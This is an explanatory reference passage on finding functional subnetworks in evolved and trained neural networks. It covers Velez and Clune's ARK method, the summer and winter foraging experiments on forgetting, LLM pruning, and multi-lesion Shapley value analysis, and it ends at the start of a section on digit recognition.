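Testing every subset of all 216 connections together would take $2^{216}$ tests, or about $10^{65}$. Velez and Clune extracted 80 CFNs from each of 200 networks. Even if every network had been fully connected, this would have meant testing about 557 million sets, a number the computing cluster they used could handle.

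The eight nodes with 12 incoming connections account for 94 percent of the work. Doubling their connections to 24 each would raise the number of sets for the third layer from about 33,000 to 134 million. At a million sets a second, a node with 30 connections takes 18 minutes, one with 40 takes 13 days, and one with 50 takes 36 years. A node with a thousand connections has about $10^{301}$ sets. Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer a trillion times as fast could handle only 40 more connections per node in the same time.

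One could test the small sets first and stop at the first that passes. For the node with weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, this could find the answer in two tests at a threshold of 0.70. A node with a thousand inputs has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, which would still be few enough to test if three connections were enough, but it has about $8\times10^{12}$ sets of five and $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten.

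Nodes of that size are normal in language models, and researchers face almost the same choice when they prune a model, or delete some of its weights to reduce the computation it needs. They usually fix the number of weights to keep and look for the set with the lowest error, whereas ARK fixes the error level and looks for the smallest set. Both approaches can leave the remaining weights unchanged. Zimmer, Roux and colleagues (2025) point out in *SparseSwaps* that finding the best set is NP-hard even for a single node. In LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small language model, some layers have 11,008 nodes with 4,096 incoming weights each. If half the weights are removed from each of those nodes, there are about $10^{1231}$ candidate sets per node.

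Their method starts from a rough choice of which weights to delete and improves it by swaps. Each swap restores one deleted weight and deletes a kept one, and the search ends when no single swap lowers the error. With half the weights deleted, there are about 4.2 million possible swaps at each step, which a graphics processor can handle. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025) instead makes the problem tractable by letting each weight be partly kept, then rounds the result. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best set of weights.

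Zimmer and colleagues also give an example of why a search can't judge each connection separately. Suppose that on some input the deleted weights would have contributed 10 and −1, so the total is off by 9. The surviving weights contribute 9 and −9. The best swap restores the −1 and deletes the −9, which leaves an error of 1. Choosing the best weight to restore and the best one to delete independently would instead restore the 10 and delete the −9, which increases the error to 10. ARK avoids this mistake by testing every combination, which takes an exponential amount of computation.

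The swap method is fast partly because it measures error in a node's total input, before the activation function. The squared error then depends only on the weights and on how each pair of inputs varies together, and a program can compute these pairwise values once and reuse them. ARK measures error after the activation function, so it can't use this shortcut. The two measures can differ a lot. Keeping only $x_1$ in the worked node leaves an error of about 0.32 in the total input but practically none in the activation, because the switch gives almost the same output for both inputs.

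### What a node-by-node search can miss

ARK tests each node with the activations recorded from the original network. In the reduced network, upstream nodes have also lost connections and may produce different activations, so a node's SER doesn't include errors passed on from them.

For example, a network might have a chain of four nodes that ends at an output, with one node in each layer after the inputs. Each node copies the one before it on 88 of 100 test inputs. On the other 12, additional connections flip the copied value. Dropping the additional connections gives each node an SER of 0.69, so at a threshold of 0.70 ARK drops them all. If the four nodes have their exceptions on different inputs, the reduced network's output is wrong on 48 of the 100 inputs. But if the first two nodes share the same 12 exceptions and the last two share another 12, each pair of flips cancels and the output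 is always right, even though the SERs are the same.

The threshold loop would detect the first case because fitness would fall, but it can only respond by lowering the threshold for the whole network. One fragile node can therefore make ARK keep idle connections everywhere else. A separate threshold for each node would avoid this, but there would be many more combinations to try.

How much an error matters also depends on where it occurs. If a node's total input is 0.4, subtracting 0.1 has almost no effect on its activation. If the total is 0, adding 0.1 takes the activation from 0 to 0.92. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, measured something similar in language models. They added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and followed it through the later layers. Noise of 1 percent usually grew when added to an early layer and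 shrank when added to a middle or late one. Noise of 0.01 percent grew wherever they added it. Using these measurements to decide how much to prune each layer modestly improved two existing methods. With 70 percent of the weights removed overall, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 7 percent, so the local scores had evidently left out useful information.

*Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) describes the sum of the layers' local errors as a common substitute for the error of the whole model, which is much harder to minimise. The substitute works best when pruning does a lot of damage. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 60 percent of its weights removed, Zimmer and colleagues cut the local error by 40 percent, and perplexity improved from 21.5 to 19.0. With only 50 percent removed, they cut the local error by 36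 percent, but perplexity worsened slightly, from 10.1 to 10.3. The text sample used to measure the error was part of the problem, since a larger sample gave a slight improvement at 50 percent too. ARK depends on its activation record in the same way, but the foraging task is much easier to cover because it has only eight foods.

Choosing the smallest set at every node doesn't always give the smallest network. Suppose an output can be computed either from node A alone or from nodes B and C together. ARK chooses A because that takes one connection instead of two. If A needs five connections of its own while B and C need one each, the resulting network has six connections, but choosing B and C would have given four. ARK can't reverse this choice because it has already deleted the connections from B and C by the time it examines A.

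## Testing the extracted networks: the summer and winter foraging task

Velez and Clune needed ARK to test a hypothesis about forgetting. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) had proposed in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* that modular networks should be better at keeping old skills. If each skill has its own module, a network can learn a new skill by changing the weights in one module without changing the others. Testing this requires knowing whether a network has a module for each skill, which Q doesn't measure.

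### The 2015 experiment

The networks in the 2015 experiment controlled a simulated forager that met food items one at a time and decided whether to eat each one. Summer and winter alternated for three years, and each season lasted five days. Each season had its own four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, which the forager could tell apart only by eating them. If it still remembered the summer foods when summer returned, it could avoid eating the poisonous ones again.

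The networks learned through neuromodulation, in which some nodes send signals that speed up, slow down or reverse learning in the connections into other nodes. In principle, this lets one part of a network learn while the rest stays fixed.

Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks for performance alone in 100 runs and added a penalty on connections in another 100. The penalty raised Q, and it raised the median performance score from 0.78 to 0.94. To check whether memory was the reason, they evolved networks again but reset the learned weights to random values at every change of season. Both groups then scored 0.91, which is good evidence that the penalty had helped networks retain what they had learned. The networks without the penalty scored higher with the resets than without them, presumably because their old learning had interfered with new learning.

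It is much less clear that modules were responsible. Ellefsen and colleagues looked for a division between the food inputs and the inputs for reward and punishment. The division with the highest Q separated these in 31 percent of runs with the penalty and 4 percent of runs without it. But this division separates the learning machinery from the skills, rather than the summer skill from the winter skill. Velez and Clune point out that the networks had no separate modules for the two seasons, which left the main idea untested. The penalised networks also had fewer connections (a median of 35.5, against 82), and Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that sparsity alone reduced forgetting.

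ARK would not have helped with these networks because they had a single output for both seasons. A summer search and a winter search over the same activation record would start at the same node and return the same subnetwork.

### The 2017 task

Velez and Clune kept the seasons but changed much of the rest:

| | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Foods | four per season, each with its own input | the same eight in both seasons, described by three shared inputs |
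| Outputs | one | one per season |
| Nodes per layer | 10, 10, 4, 2, 1 | 5, 12, 8, 6, 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Most of these changes were meant to make modular solutions easier to evolve. The wider layers, for example, leave more room for separate paths. The shared food inputs in the 2017 networks probably made modular solutions harder to evolve, since Béna and Goodman found that giving each module its own input strongly encourages specialization.

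Each food is a list of three numbers, each 1 or −1. In each season, one of the three positions is the "decision bit", and its value alone determines whether a food is nutritious. A summer rule might be "eat if the first number is −1" and a winter rule "eat if the second number is 1". There are six possible rules (three positions, two values), and an environment consists of a randomly chosen rule for each season and an order of foods. The rules stay the same for the forager's whole life. The last two inputs carry feedback, one for each season. The feedback is 1 after the forager eats something nutritious, −1 after something poisonous, and 0 if it didn't eat or if it's the other season.

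The fitness formula is

$$\text{fitness} = 0.5 + \frac{\text{nutritious food eaten} - \text{poisonous food eaten}}{\text{total food}}$$

Over a lifetime the forager meets 8 foods a day for 30 days, or 240 items, of which 120 are nutritious. If it eats exactly those, its fitness is 0.5 + 120/240 = 1. Eating everything or eating nothing gives a fitness of 0.5.

Velez and Clune tested ordinary neuromodulation and a new kind based on diffusion, each with and without the penalty on connections. They ran evolution 50 times for each of these four treatments, with 400 networks over 20,000 generations. They drew new environments in every generation, so the networks had to learn and could not rely on a fixed rule built in by evolution.

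Velez and Clune then placed the best network from each run in 80 new environments. In each one, the network first went through a full lifetime with learning on. They then froze the learned weights, tested the network again and ran ARK on it. The learned weights differ between environments, so each network produced 80 CFNs.

### Diffusion-based neuromodulation

Both kinds of neuromodulation use the same learning rule. After each input, the weight of a connection changes by

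$$\Delta w = \eta\, m\, a_{\text{from}}\, a_{\text{to}}$$

where $a_{\text{from}}$ and $a_{\text{to}}$ are the activations of the two nodes it joins, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m$ is the modulatory signal at the receiving node. If $m$ is 0, the weight stays as it is.

In ordinary neuromodulation, $m$ arrives through connections from special modulatory nodes, so evolution would have to wire up each node in a group correctly to confine summer learning to that group. In diffusion-based neuromodulation, $m$ depends on a node's position on a plane. Velez and Clune placed a summer source on the left of the plane and a winter source on the right. Each source releases a simulated chemical that weakens with distance and stops at 1.5 units. The summer source's strength equals the summer feedback, so it is 0 throughout the winter. The winter source works the same way.

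The sources are six units apart, so no node is within reach of both. No connection can therefore change in both seasons, however the network evolves. Evolution must still produce wiring and starting weights that let learning in the areas around the two sources lead to the right decisions.

### What the networks remembered

Velez and Clune counted a network as correct on a season's rule if, with learning off, it ate all the nutritious foods and none of the poisonous ones. They tested both rules at the end of every season and counted a "perfect association" if the network was correct on both. The forager hasn't been through a winter by the end of the first summer, so it can normally achieve at most five perfect associations in six seasons, or 400 over 80 environments.

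| Median result | With diffusion | Without diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect associations | 395 (381 with the penalty) | 84 (with or without the penalty) |
| Known rules retained into the next season | 91.8% | 29.6% |
| Fitness with learning off | 1 | 0.75 |

The 84 almost certainly comes from environments where summer and winter have the same rule, not from memory. With six possible rules, this will happen about one time in six, and it happened in 14 of the 80 environments. In those environments, a network that has learned one rule has learned both, in all six seasons, which gives 14 × 6 = 84.

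This explanation also suggests that summer learning in the networks without diffusion must have changed their winter decisions too. To reach six out of six, a network's winter output must already be right at the end of the first summer, before any winter feedback has arrived. This effect is harmless when the two rules are the same, but otherwise it is the interference that causes forgetting.

The 29.6 percent has nearly the same explanation. At each of the five changes of season, a network that forgets completely whenever the rules differ would keep both rules in each of the 14 lucky environments and lose the one rule that counts in each of the other 66. It would keep 140 of 470 rules in total, or 29.8 percent. The typical network without diffusion apparently remembered almost nothing.

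Retention can also be misleading because it is a percentage of what a network had learned. Ellefsen and colleagues had found networks that never forgot anything because they hadn't learned anything, and they left the weaker half of their runs out of that analysis. Velez and Clune instead added the fitness test with learning off, in which a network can't make up for forgetting by relearning. The last season before the test is winter, so a network that forgets retains only the winter rule. If it gets all the winter foods and half the summer foods right, its fitness is 0.75, which is the median for the networks without diffusion.

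The comparison is a controlled experiment with 50 runs per treatment, and the differences are very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). On this task, diffusion clearly prevented forgetting in most networks. Without diffusion, the penalty on connections made no difference to performance, even though its large effect in 2015 had suggested the hypothesis. Velez and Clune think the new task was easy enough that networks didn't need the penalty's help.

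### What the extracted networks looked like

Before ARK, the best and worst networks had no obvious differences, but their CFNs looked quite different. Most CFNs from the best networks, with or without diffusion, had one of two forms. The more common form had two separate paths, one from the summer decision bit to the summer output and one from the winter decision bit to the winter output. In the other form, a single connection left the decision bit and then branched into a summer path and a winter path. This could occur when both seasons used the same decision bit, which should happen in about a third of environments.

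The CFNs of the worst networks, all without diffusion, were more varied. In some, a decision bit or an output was disconnected from everything else. In others, connections came from irrelevant inputs or crossed from one module to the other. The weakest diffusion networks, which still did better than the worst networks without diffusion, had a mixture of good and bad patterns. Velez and Clune call these descriptions qualitative. They published 20 more CFNs for the best and worst network of each treatment, but did not count how often each pattern occurred.

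Velez and Clune measured the Q of the CFNs. Two unconnected paths with the same number of connections have a Q of at least 0.5, for the same reason as two unconnected triangles, and connections between the paths lower it. The diffusion networks had clearly higher scores. When Velez and Clune plotted the scores against retention and against fitness with learning off, all but a few of the networks that were high on both were diffusion networks. They concluded that diffusion is a strong way to produce functional modules, but that the modules themselves prevent forgetting.

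The plots are weak evidence for the second part of that conclusion. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes how pooling two groups that differ on two variables can make those variables correlate, even if they are unrelated within each group. Diffusion networks forget less and have more modular CFNs, so a pooled plot would slope upwards even if modularity had no effect on memory. The networks without diffusion that were both modular and good at remembering are stronger evidence, since diffusion can't explain them. But there are few of them, and they don't establish whether the modularity or the good memory came first.

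ARK analyses each network after its last winter, which makes the direction of causation a serious problem. If the network has forgotten the summer rule by then, ARK cannot find it. A low Q, or a summer output with nothing useful feeding into it, may therefore be a result of forgetting rather than its cause.

A better test is to fix the modules in advance and compare networks with and without them. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on one task, then another, then the first again. Some networks had two separate groups of 25 nodes, one for each task, and others had a single group of 50. The separate groups kept interference low in every condition. The single group did about as well when it started with large weights or when both tasks followed the same rule, but it forgot a lot when it started with small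 weights and the rules were very different.

So modules can protect an old skill, though this matters only where the skills would otherwise interfere. Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of modularity, because Korte and colleagues sent each task's inputs to its own group of nodes, which also largely confined learning to that group.

### Fitness as a test of the extracted network

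Every CFN is at least as fit as the original network, but this isn't evidence that ARK found the right connections. The loop that sets the error threshold stops just before fitness falls, so the method would have discarded any result that failed the test. Makin and Orban de Xivry call the general mistake circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to select what they will study and then to test it. The usual remedy is to select with one part of the data and test with another. That is difficult in the foraging task because there are only eight foods, and a fair test of the network must include all of them.

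The best networks shrank to a few thin paths. The method did not guarantee a CFN this small, since the loop could have stopped with almost the whole network intact.

Researchers who look for small subnetworks in language models have the same problem. They call such a subnetwork a circuit, and they often judge it by its faithfulness, which is how closely its output matches that of the full model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits also does better on examples that weren't used to choose between them. Among circuits found by one search method, it did not do better in 24 percent of pairs when the removed signals were replaced with signals from other inputs, and in 46 percent when they were replaced with averages. In the second case, choosing by faithfulness, the measure that guided the search, was little better than choosing at random.

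*MechRL* (2026) uses three other tests: whether a circuit contains the parts that human researchers had already identified, whether removing it from the full model destroys the behaviour, and whether a random subnetwork of the same size fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of equal size, and every circuit beat all 100. Velez and Clune did not make this comparison, but their CFNs would probably pass it easily, because a few connections picked at random would rarely join the right input to the right output.

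The foraging task has a known answer to compare with, because the experimenter knows the decision bits in every environment. A CFN with perfect fitness must include these bits, since no other input reveals which foods are safe. It could also include the other food inputs, so the comparison mainly tests whether ARK leaves those out. ARK appears to have done so in most CFNs from the best networks, and a count over all 16,000 CFNs would show how often.

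### Knocking out one connection at a time

The main independent check was a knockout experiment on the CFNs. Velez and Clune removed one connection from the summer, winter or common module and measured summer and winter fitness separately. For comparison, they measured both scores with nothing removed and after removing a random connection.

The results matched the labels in all four treatments. Removing a summer connection lowered only the summer score, removing a winter connection lowered only the winter score, and removing a common connection lowered both.

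Part of this outcome follows from how ARK labels connections. It labels any connection that leads to both outputs within the CFN as "common", so a summer connection has no route to the winter output, and removing it can't change any winter decision or the winter score.

Because ARK picks the smallest set that passes, removing a kept connection must push the error of the node it feeds above the threshold. That error could still have disappeared before it reached the output, so the summer score was not certain to drop. The knockouts indicate that the error usually did reach the output. ARK can also label a connection as common when only one season depends on it. The results suggest that this didn't happen often, because removing common connections would then have tended to hurt one season and spare the other. However, the results are summaries over thousands of CFNs, so they could hide occasional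 wrong labels.

A harder test would remove the same connections from the original network. There, a summer connection might still affect the winter output through connections that ARK had dropped, so an unchanged winter score would be evidence that the winter task doesn't depend on the removed connections. But backup connections could compensate for the removed ones and hide their effect.

The check tests the summer labels well in the diffusion networks but hardly at all in most of the networks without diffusion, which could barely apply the summer rule by the time of the test. Their summer fitness was already low, and Velez and Clune acknowledge that the drop after a knockout is difficult to see. A network that guesses in summer scores about 0.5 for that season, the same as one whose summer output is stuck at 0. Removing a summer connection can therefore hardly lower the summer score, and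 an unchanged summer score after removing a winter connection is not evidence that the labels are correct.

### What the experimenters supplied in advance

Velez and Clune designed the task so that they would know the right decomposition beforehand, and designed diffusion to favour it. Each season had its own output, feedback input and chemical source. They also chose which output to read in each season, so the network never had to infer the season. The separate outputs also gave each ARK search an obvious starting node.

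The hand-placed sources affect what the experiment can show about the 2015 hypothesis. Ellefsen and colleagues expected modules to form first and make it possible to learn in one place at a time. In the diffusion networks, the sources confined learning to one place from the beginning, and the modules formed there. Velez and Clune recognise this difference and suggest that both processes may be at work, since later learning takes place inside modules that have already formed. They also suggest that evolution may have made the networks more likely to form modules, but they did not try to separate these possibilities.

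Velez and Clune recorded how much the weights changed in each season. In the diffusion networks, the connections of the future summer module changed only in summer and those of the future winter module only in winter. In networks without diffusion, connections of every kind changed in both seasons, except in those evolved with the penalty, where only common connections changed. This fits the idea that interference caused the forgetting, although Velez and Clune did not compare the changes statistically. The distance between the sources already prevents any connection in the diffusion networks from changing in both seasons, which makes their clean separation less surprising.

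An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting both sources signal in both seasons in a diffusion network with well-formed modules. If the network then forgot a skill, modules alone would not be enough to protect it, and the protection would have to come from keeping learning out of the module not in use.

In preliminary experiments, Velez and Clune tried to let evolution place the sources, using modulatory nodes that could release the chemical themselves. But evolution often added stray connections into those nodes, so learning was no longer specific to one season, or put the nodes so close together that learning was no longer confined to separate areas.

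## Backup parts and multiple lesions in evolved agents

For their season knockouts, Velez and Clune removed one connection at a time from networks that ARK had already reduced. Both choices affect the results if two parts of a network can do the same job. Removing one of them from the original network has no effect, but removing it after ARK has deleted the other can destroy the function. Years before SRC, a group around Eytan Ruppin at Tel-Aviv University had encountered the problem of backups in evolved networks. They lesioned many combinations of parts and used the results to calculate how much each part contributes.

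### Lesions in foraging agents

The group's agents live on a grid with poison scattered everywhere and food in only one corner. An agent has to find the food zone, stay there and eat, but it can tell food from poison only in the square it is standing on. According to the textbook chapter *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, the networks had five sensory nodes, four motor nodes and 6 to 41 hidden nodes, with connections running in every direction. Successful networks evolved one or a few "command neurons", nodes that switched the agent from navigating to foraging once it had eaten its first piece of food.

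To find out which lesion methods would work on such networks, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, first built a ten-node network by hand, so that they knew what each node did. Correlating each node's activity with performance gave a high value to node 9, which has no effect on performance. Removing nodes one at a time missed nodes 4, 5 and 6, which were partly redundant. Their own method lesions several nodes at once and fits a formula to the results:

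$$\text{predicted performance} = f\Big(\sum_i m_i c_i\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if node $i$ is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, $c_i$ is the node's contribution, and $f$ is a curve that never falls as the sum rises. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the curve and the contributions. It needed only 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, and on a test set of 230 combinations its predictions correlated with actual performance at 0.998.

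On three evolved agents, the correlations were between 0.992 and 0.9999. The command neurons received high contributions in all three. The motor nodes received almost none in an agent that had a position sensor, but substantial ones in the two agents that used feedback from their motors as a kind of memory. This matched what the researchers had already found by other means. The three agents had localization scores of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, on a scale where 0 means all nodes contribute equally and 1 means a single node makes the entire contribution. Contributions were therefore fairly spread out, even in agents with a command neuron.

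*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) examined this approach more thoroughly on evolved agents, calling it functional contribution analysis. The method predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions did. The paper also applied it to connections to identify the most important wiring.

However, a formula based on one sum can't describe every network. Suppose a signal can take either of two routes, one through connections A and B and the other through C and D, and each route needs both of its connections. The network works with only A and B or only C and D, but fails with only A and C or only B and D. The two working pairs contain the same four connections as the two failing pairs, so their contributions add up to the same total. No choice of contributions can therefore give both working pairs a higher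 sum than both failing pairs.

### The Shapley value

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) presented multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which doesn't need such a formula. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In MSA, the participants are a network's nodes or connections, and the proceeds are the network's performance.

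Imagine that all the parts start out lesioned and the experimenter restores them one at a time, in some order. Each restoration changes the performance by some amount. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes, over all possible orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, write it as

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big(v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big)$$

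where $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is one of their $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the performance when only the parts in $S$ are intact. A part that never makes a difference gets 0. Two interchangeable parts get the same value, and all the values together add up to the difference between the intact network and the fully lesioned one.

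The "or" and "and" circuits from the beginning of this reference show what the Shapley value adds to single knockouts. To keep the numbers simple, let $v$ be 1 if the function works and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Backups: either A or B is enough | Joint: A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\text{none})$, $v(A)$, $v(B)$, $v(AB)$ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Loss from knocking out A alone | 0 | 1 |
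| Loss from knocking out B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from A when restored first | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from A when restored second | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of B | ½ | ½ |
| $v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\text{none})$ | −1 | +1 |

Each circuit has one function to account for, but the single knockouts assign a total of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. The Shapley values add up to 1 in both cases, but they are also identical, so they can't distinguish a pair of backups from a pair of parts that are both needed. Single knockouts can, but they can't distinguish a backup from an idle part, since removing either one doesn't reduce performance. The localization score has the same weakness as the Shapley values, because equal contributions give 0 whether the parts duplicate each other or depend on each other.

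The interaction term in the last row of the table distinguishes the two cases. For two parts, it is the negative of the measure that Mahdavi and colleagues calculated from the damage caused by single and double removals. In a larger network, Fakhar and Hilgetag average it over the possible combinations of the other parts. They call a positive result synergy and a negative one redundancy.

In the network with two routes, knocking out any one connection has an effect of 0 and every Shapley value is ¼, so neither measure shows which connections belong together. The interaction term is +⅔ for A and B, which share a route, and −⅓ for A and C, which don't, so one could reconstruct both routes from the pairwise terms.

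### What multiple lesions cost

A network with 100 connections has $2^{100}$ possible combinations of lesions, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) therefore introduced variants of MSA for larger networks and used them on foraging agents with up to 100 elements.

The simplest way to save work is to sample orders at random instead of going through all $n!$. Each order takes about $n$ tests, and the error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For either of the two backups in the table, the gain is 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so the standard deviation is ½. After 1,000 orders, the standard error is ½/√1,000, or about 0.016, which is easily small enough to distinguish ½ from 0.

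Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for the 19 nodes of their network and 1,000 for its 51 connections. This came to about 70,000 combinations, whereas the connections alone have about $2\times10^{15}$ possible combinations. They tested each combination in 16 games, so the analysis took more than a million games. For the interaction terms, they had to cover 1,275 pairs of connections and used only 100 orders, which makes the random error about three times as large as with 1,000.

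Sampling also makes MSA possible on much larger models, if they are divided into large enough parts. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the language model Mixtral 8x7B, using as parts the model's 256 "experts", subnetworks of which only a few are active at a time. With 256 parts, 1,000 orders require about 256,000 tests. Applying the same approach to the model's billions of individual connections would require far too many tests.

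For some networks, gradients offer a cheaper way to share out credit. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a toy network that computes $d=a+b-ab$. If the inputs are 0 or 1, this is the "or" function. Now raise both inputs gradually from 0 to 1. When both have reached some value $\alpha$, a small increase in $a$ raises the output by $1-\alpha$ times as much. The contribution of $a$ is the sum of these small effects:

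$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

The input $b$ also gets ½, and the calculation required no lesions. Liu and colleagues found that their measure matched the Shapley values of the paths in this toy network, while the effects of removing one path at a time from the full network did not. The two measures don't always match in nonlinear networks. This calculation also gives ½ and ½ for the "and" function $ab$, so it can't replace the interaction term.

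### Finding the connections that count

MSA is useful for networks where several subproblems share their outputs, because it needs only a score for the subproblem, while ARK needs an output node for each one. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006), in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, used MSA to find the part of an agent that does the counting.

Saggie-Wexler and colleagues studied agents that had to stand still on a piece of food for an exact number of steps before they could eat it. The networks had ten nodes and 100 connections between them, and none of the nodes was a dedicated output for counting. The researchers scored this subproblem by dividing the number of food items an agent ate by the number of times it arrived at food. They lesioned connections only while the agent was on food, so that its navigation stayed intact. Each lesion replaced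 a signal with random firing at the same average rate, so they didn't have to choose a fixed value such as zero.

In an agent that had to wait seven steps, the connections with significant contributions joined only four of the ten nodes, apart from the food inputs. The activity of these nodes explained how the agent counted. Node 7 built up charge over several steps and fired on the sixth, which made the mouth close on the seventh.

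This approach could also have helped with the 2015 foraging networks, where ARK can't be used because of the shared output. Scoring each combination of lesions separately for summer and winter would give every connection two contributions, one for each season.

The counting agents also show that a change in a node's activation is a poor guide to the node's importance. Some nodes could carry a charge over from one step to the next. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues measured how often this memory changed a node's firing and how much it contributed to the agent's performance. In the seven-step agent, node 7's memory changed its firing in only about 3 percent of steps but contributed more to performance than any other node's memory. In an agent that waited five steps, node 5's memory often changed its firing but contributed almost nothing to performance.

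ARK selects connections by this kind of change. A flip on 3 percent of inputs gives an SER of 0.35, compared with 0.70 in Velez and Clune's example. In a case like node 7, only the separate fitness test could show that those inputs mattered.

### When a second lesion repairs the first

Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network to play the arcade game *Space Invaders*. It played poorly, with an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human, but it was small enough for them to lesion every node and connection one at a time. Of all the connections, removing the one from node 0 back to itself did the most damage, yet removing node 0 altogether, with all 11 of its connections including that one, did no harm.

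Node 0 is the output for "do nothing". One of the input nodes excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection, node 0 becomes so active that the agent often does nothing while under fire. If the exciting input is removed too, the inhibition is no longer needed, and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion restores a function that the first disrupted.

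A simplified version has two parts, the self-connection (L) and the exciting input (I), with the rest of the network left intact. The agent plays well with both parts, with only L, or with neither, but fails with only I.

- Knocking out L alone costs 1, and knocking out I alone costs 0.
- The Shapley value of L is ½, because restoring L helps only if I is already there.
- The Shapley value of I is −½, because restoring I does harm only if L is still missing.
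- The interaction term is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1.

The two parts have the same interaction as a pair that the function needs, even though the agent can do without both. A strong positive interaction therefore has to be interpreted alongside the parts' individual values. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the network's strongest synergy between these two connections, and the excitatory one had a large negative Shapley value.

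They conclude that single lesions give biased results and that MSA is more accurate. The first claim is convincing, since they traced the misleading result to a mechanism. Whether MSA is more accurate depends on the question. MSA ranked node 0 as the most influential node, although the intact agent plays just as well without it. That ranking averages over thousands of damaged networks, most of them very different from the working one. The single knockout is the better way to predict the effect of removing node 0 from the working network.

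The 2017 foraging networks have no loops, but a node in them could still receive one connection that excites it and another that always cancels the first. ARK tests every combination of a node's incoming connections, so it would find that both can be removed. The resulting CFN would then lack the cancelling connection, even though removing that connection alone would badly damage the original network. A method that removed connections one at a time might keep the cancelling connection for that reason.

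### A backup pair in ARK

Backups cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the summer output has no bias and receives two connections of weight 1, from nodes A and B, which always have the same activation, either 1 or −1. The output follows them perfectly. Keeping only one of the connections gives an SER of practically 0, and keeping neither gives an SER of 1. At a threshold of 0.70, ARK therefore keeps just one connection, say the one from A.

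The summer score is 1 if the output is always right and 0.5 if it is stuck at 0.

| Connections removed | Summer score, original network | Summer score, CFN |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| from A | 1 | 0.5 |
| from B | 1 | already gone |
| from both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The knockout shows that the connection from A is essential in the CFN, but the original network, which the CFN is supposed to explain, would still work without it. Such mismatches are not rare, because a search for the smallest sufficient set removes exact duplicates by design.

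Velez and Clune made their season knockouts inside CFNs, so the results show what the connections do there. Removing a summer connection from a CFN hurts performance in summer but not in winter, whether or not the original network had backups. Backups also don't affect the finding that diffusion prevented forgetting, because Velez and Clune measured memory in the original networks. It is still unknown whether those networks depended on the connections that ARK kept, and whether other connections could have done the same job.

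Backups could also make the two seasons look more separate than they were. When both seasons use the same decision bit, the summer output might receive it through two nodes, one of its own and one shared with the winter output. The CFN would then have separate paths if ARK kept the first node and a common part if it kept the second, even though the original network is the same. This makes a CFN's Q weaker evidence of how separate the skills were in the original network.

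One further measurement would test for a complete backup. Let K be the connections in the CFN and D the ones that ARK discarded, and rescale the score so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what a network without any of these connections achieves. If the original network is perfect, $v(KD)$ is 1, and so is $v(K)$, because the CFN is at least as fit. The interaction between K and D is then

$$v(KD)-v(K)-v(D)+v(\text{none}) = 1-1-v(D)+0 = -v(D)$$

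so it is enough to remove the whole CFN from the original network and see how well the discarded connections perform alone. A result of −1 would mean that they contain a complete second solution.

A result of 0 would not rule out smaller backups. If A and B both get their signal from the same node, the CFN includes the connection into that node, so removing the CFN also disables B. To find backups of this kind, one could remove each of the CFN's connections separately from the original network and compare the damage with that from removing the same connection from the CFN. A connection that matters only in the CFN has a backup in the original network. The best CFNs consist of a few thin paths, so this would take few tests per network.

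Some backups take effect only after a lesion. Liu and colleagues note that in language models, removing one part often leads others to compensate. ARK's activation record comes from the undamaged network, so a backup that activates only after a lesion would look like an idle part.

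## Digit recognition with a known answer: information relays and knockouts

Testing a method on a network whose division of labour is already known can show how often it misses backups or picks idle parts. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did this with ten nodes they wired by hand. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, did it with networks trained to read handwritten digits. They looked for the nodes that carry information about a particular digit from input to output, and checked the results with knockouts.

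### Two networks that read digits

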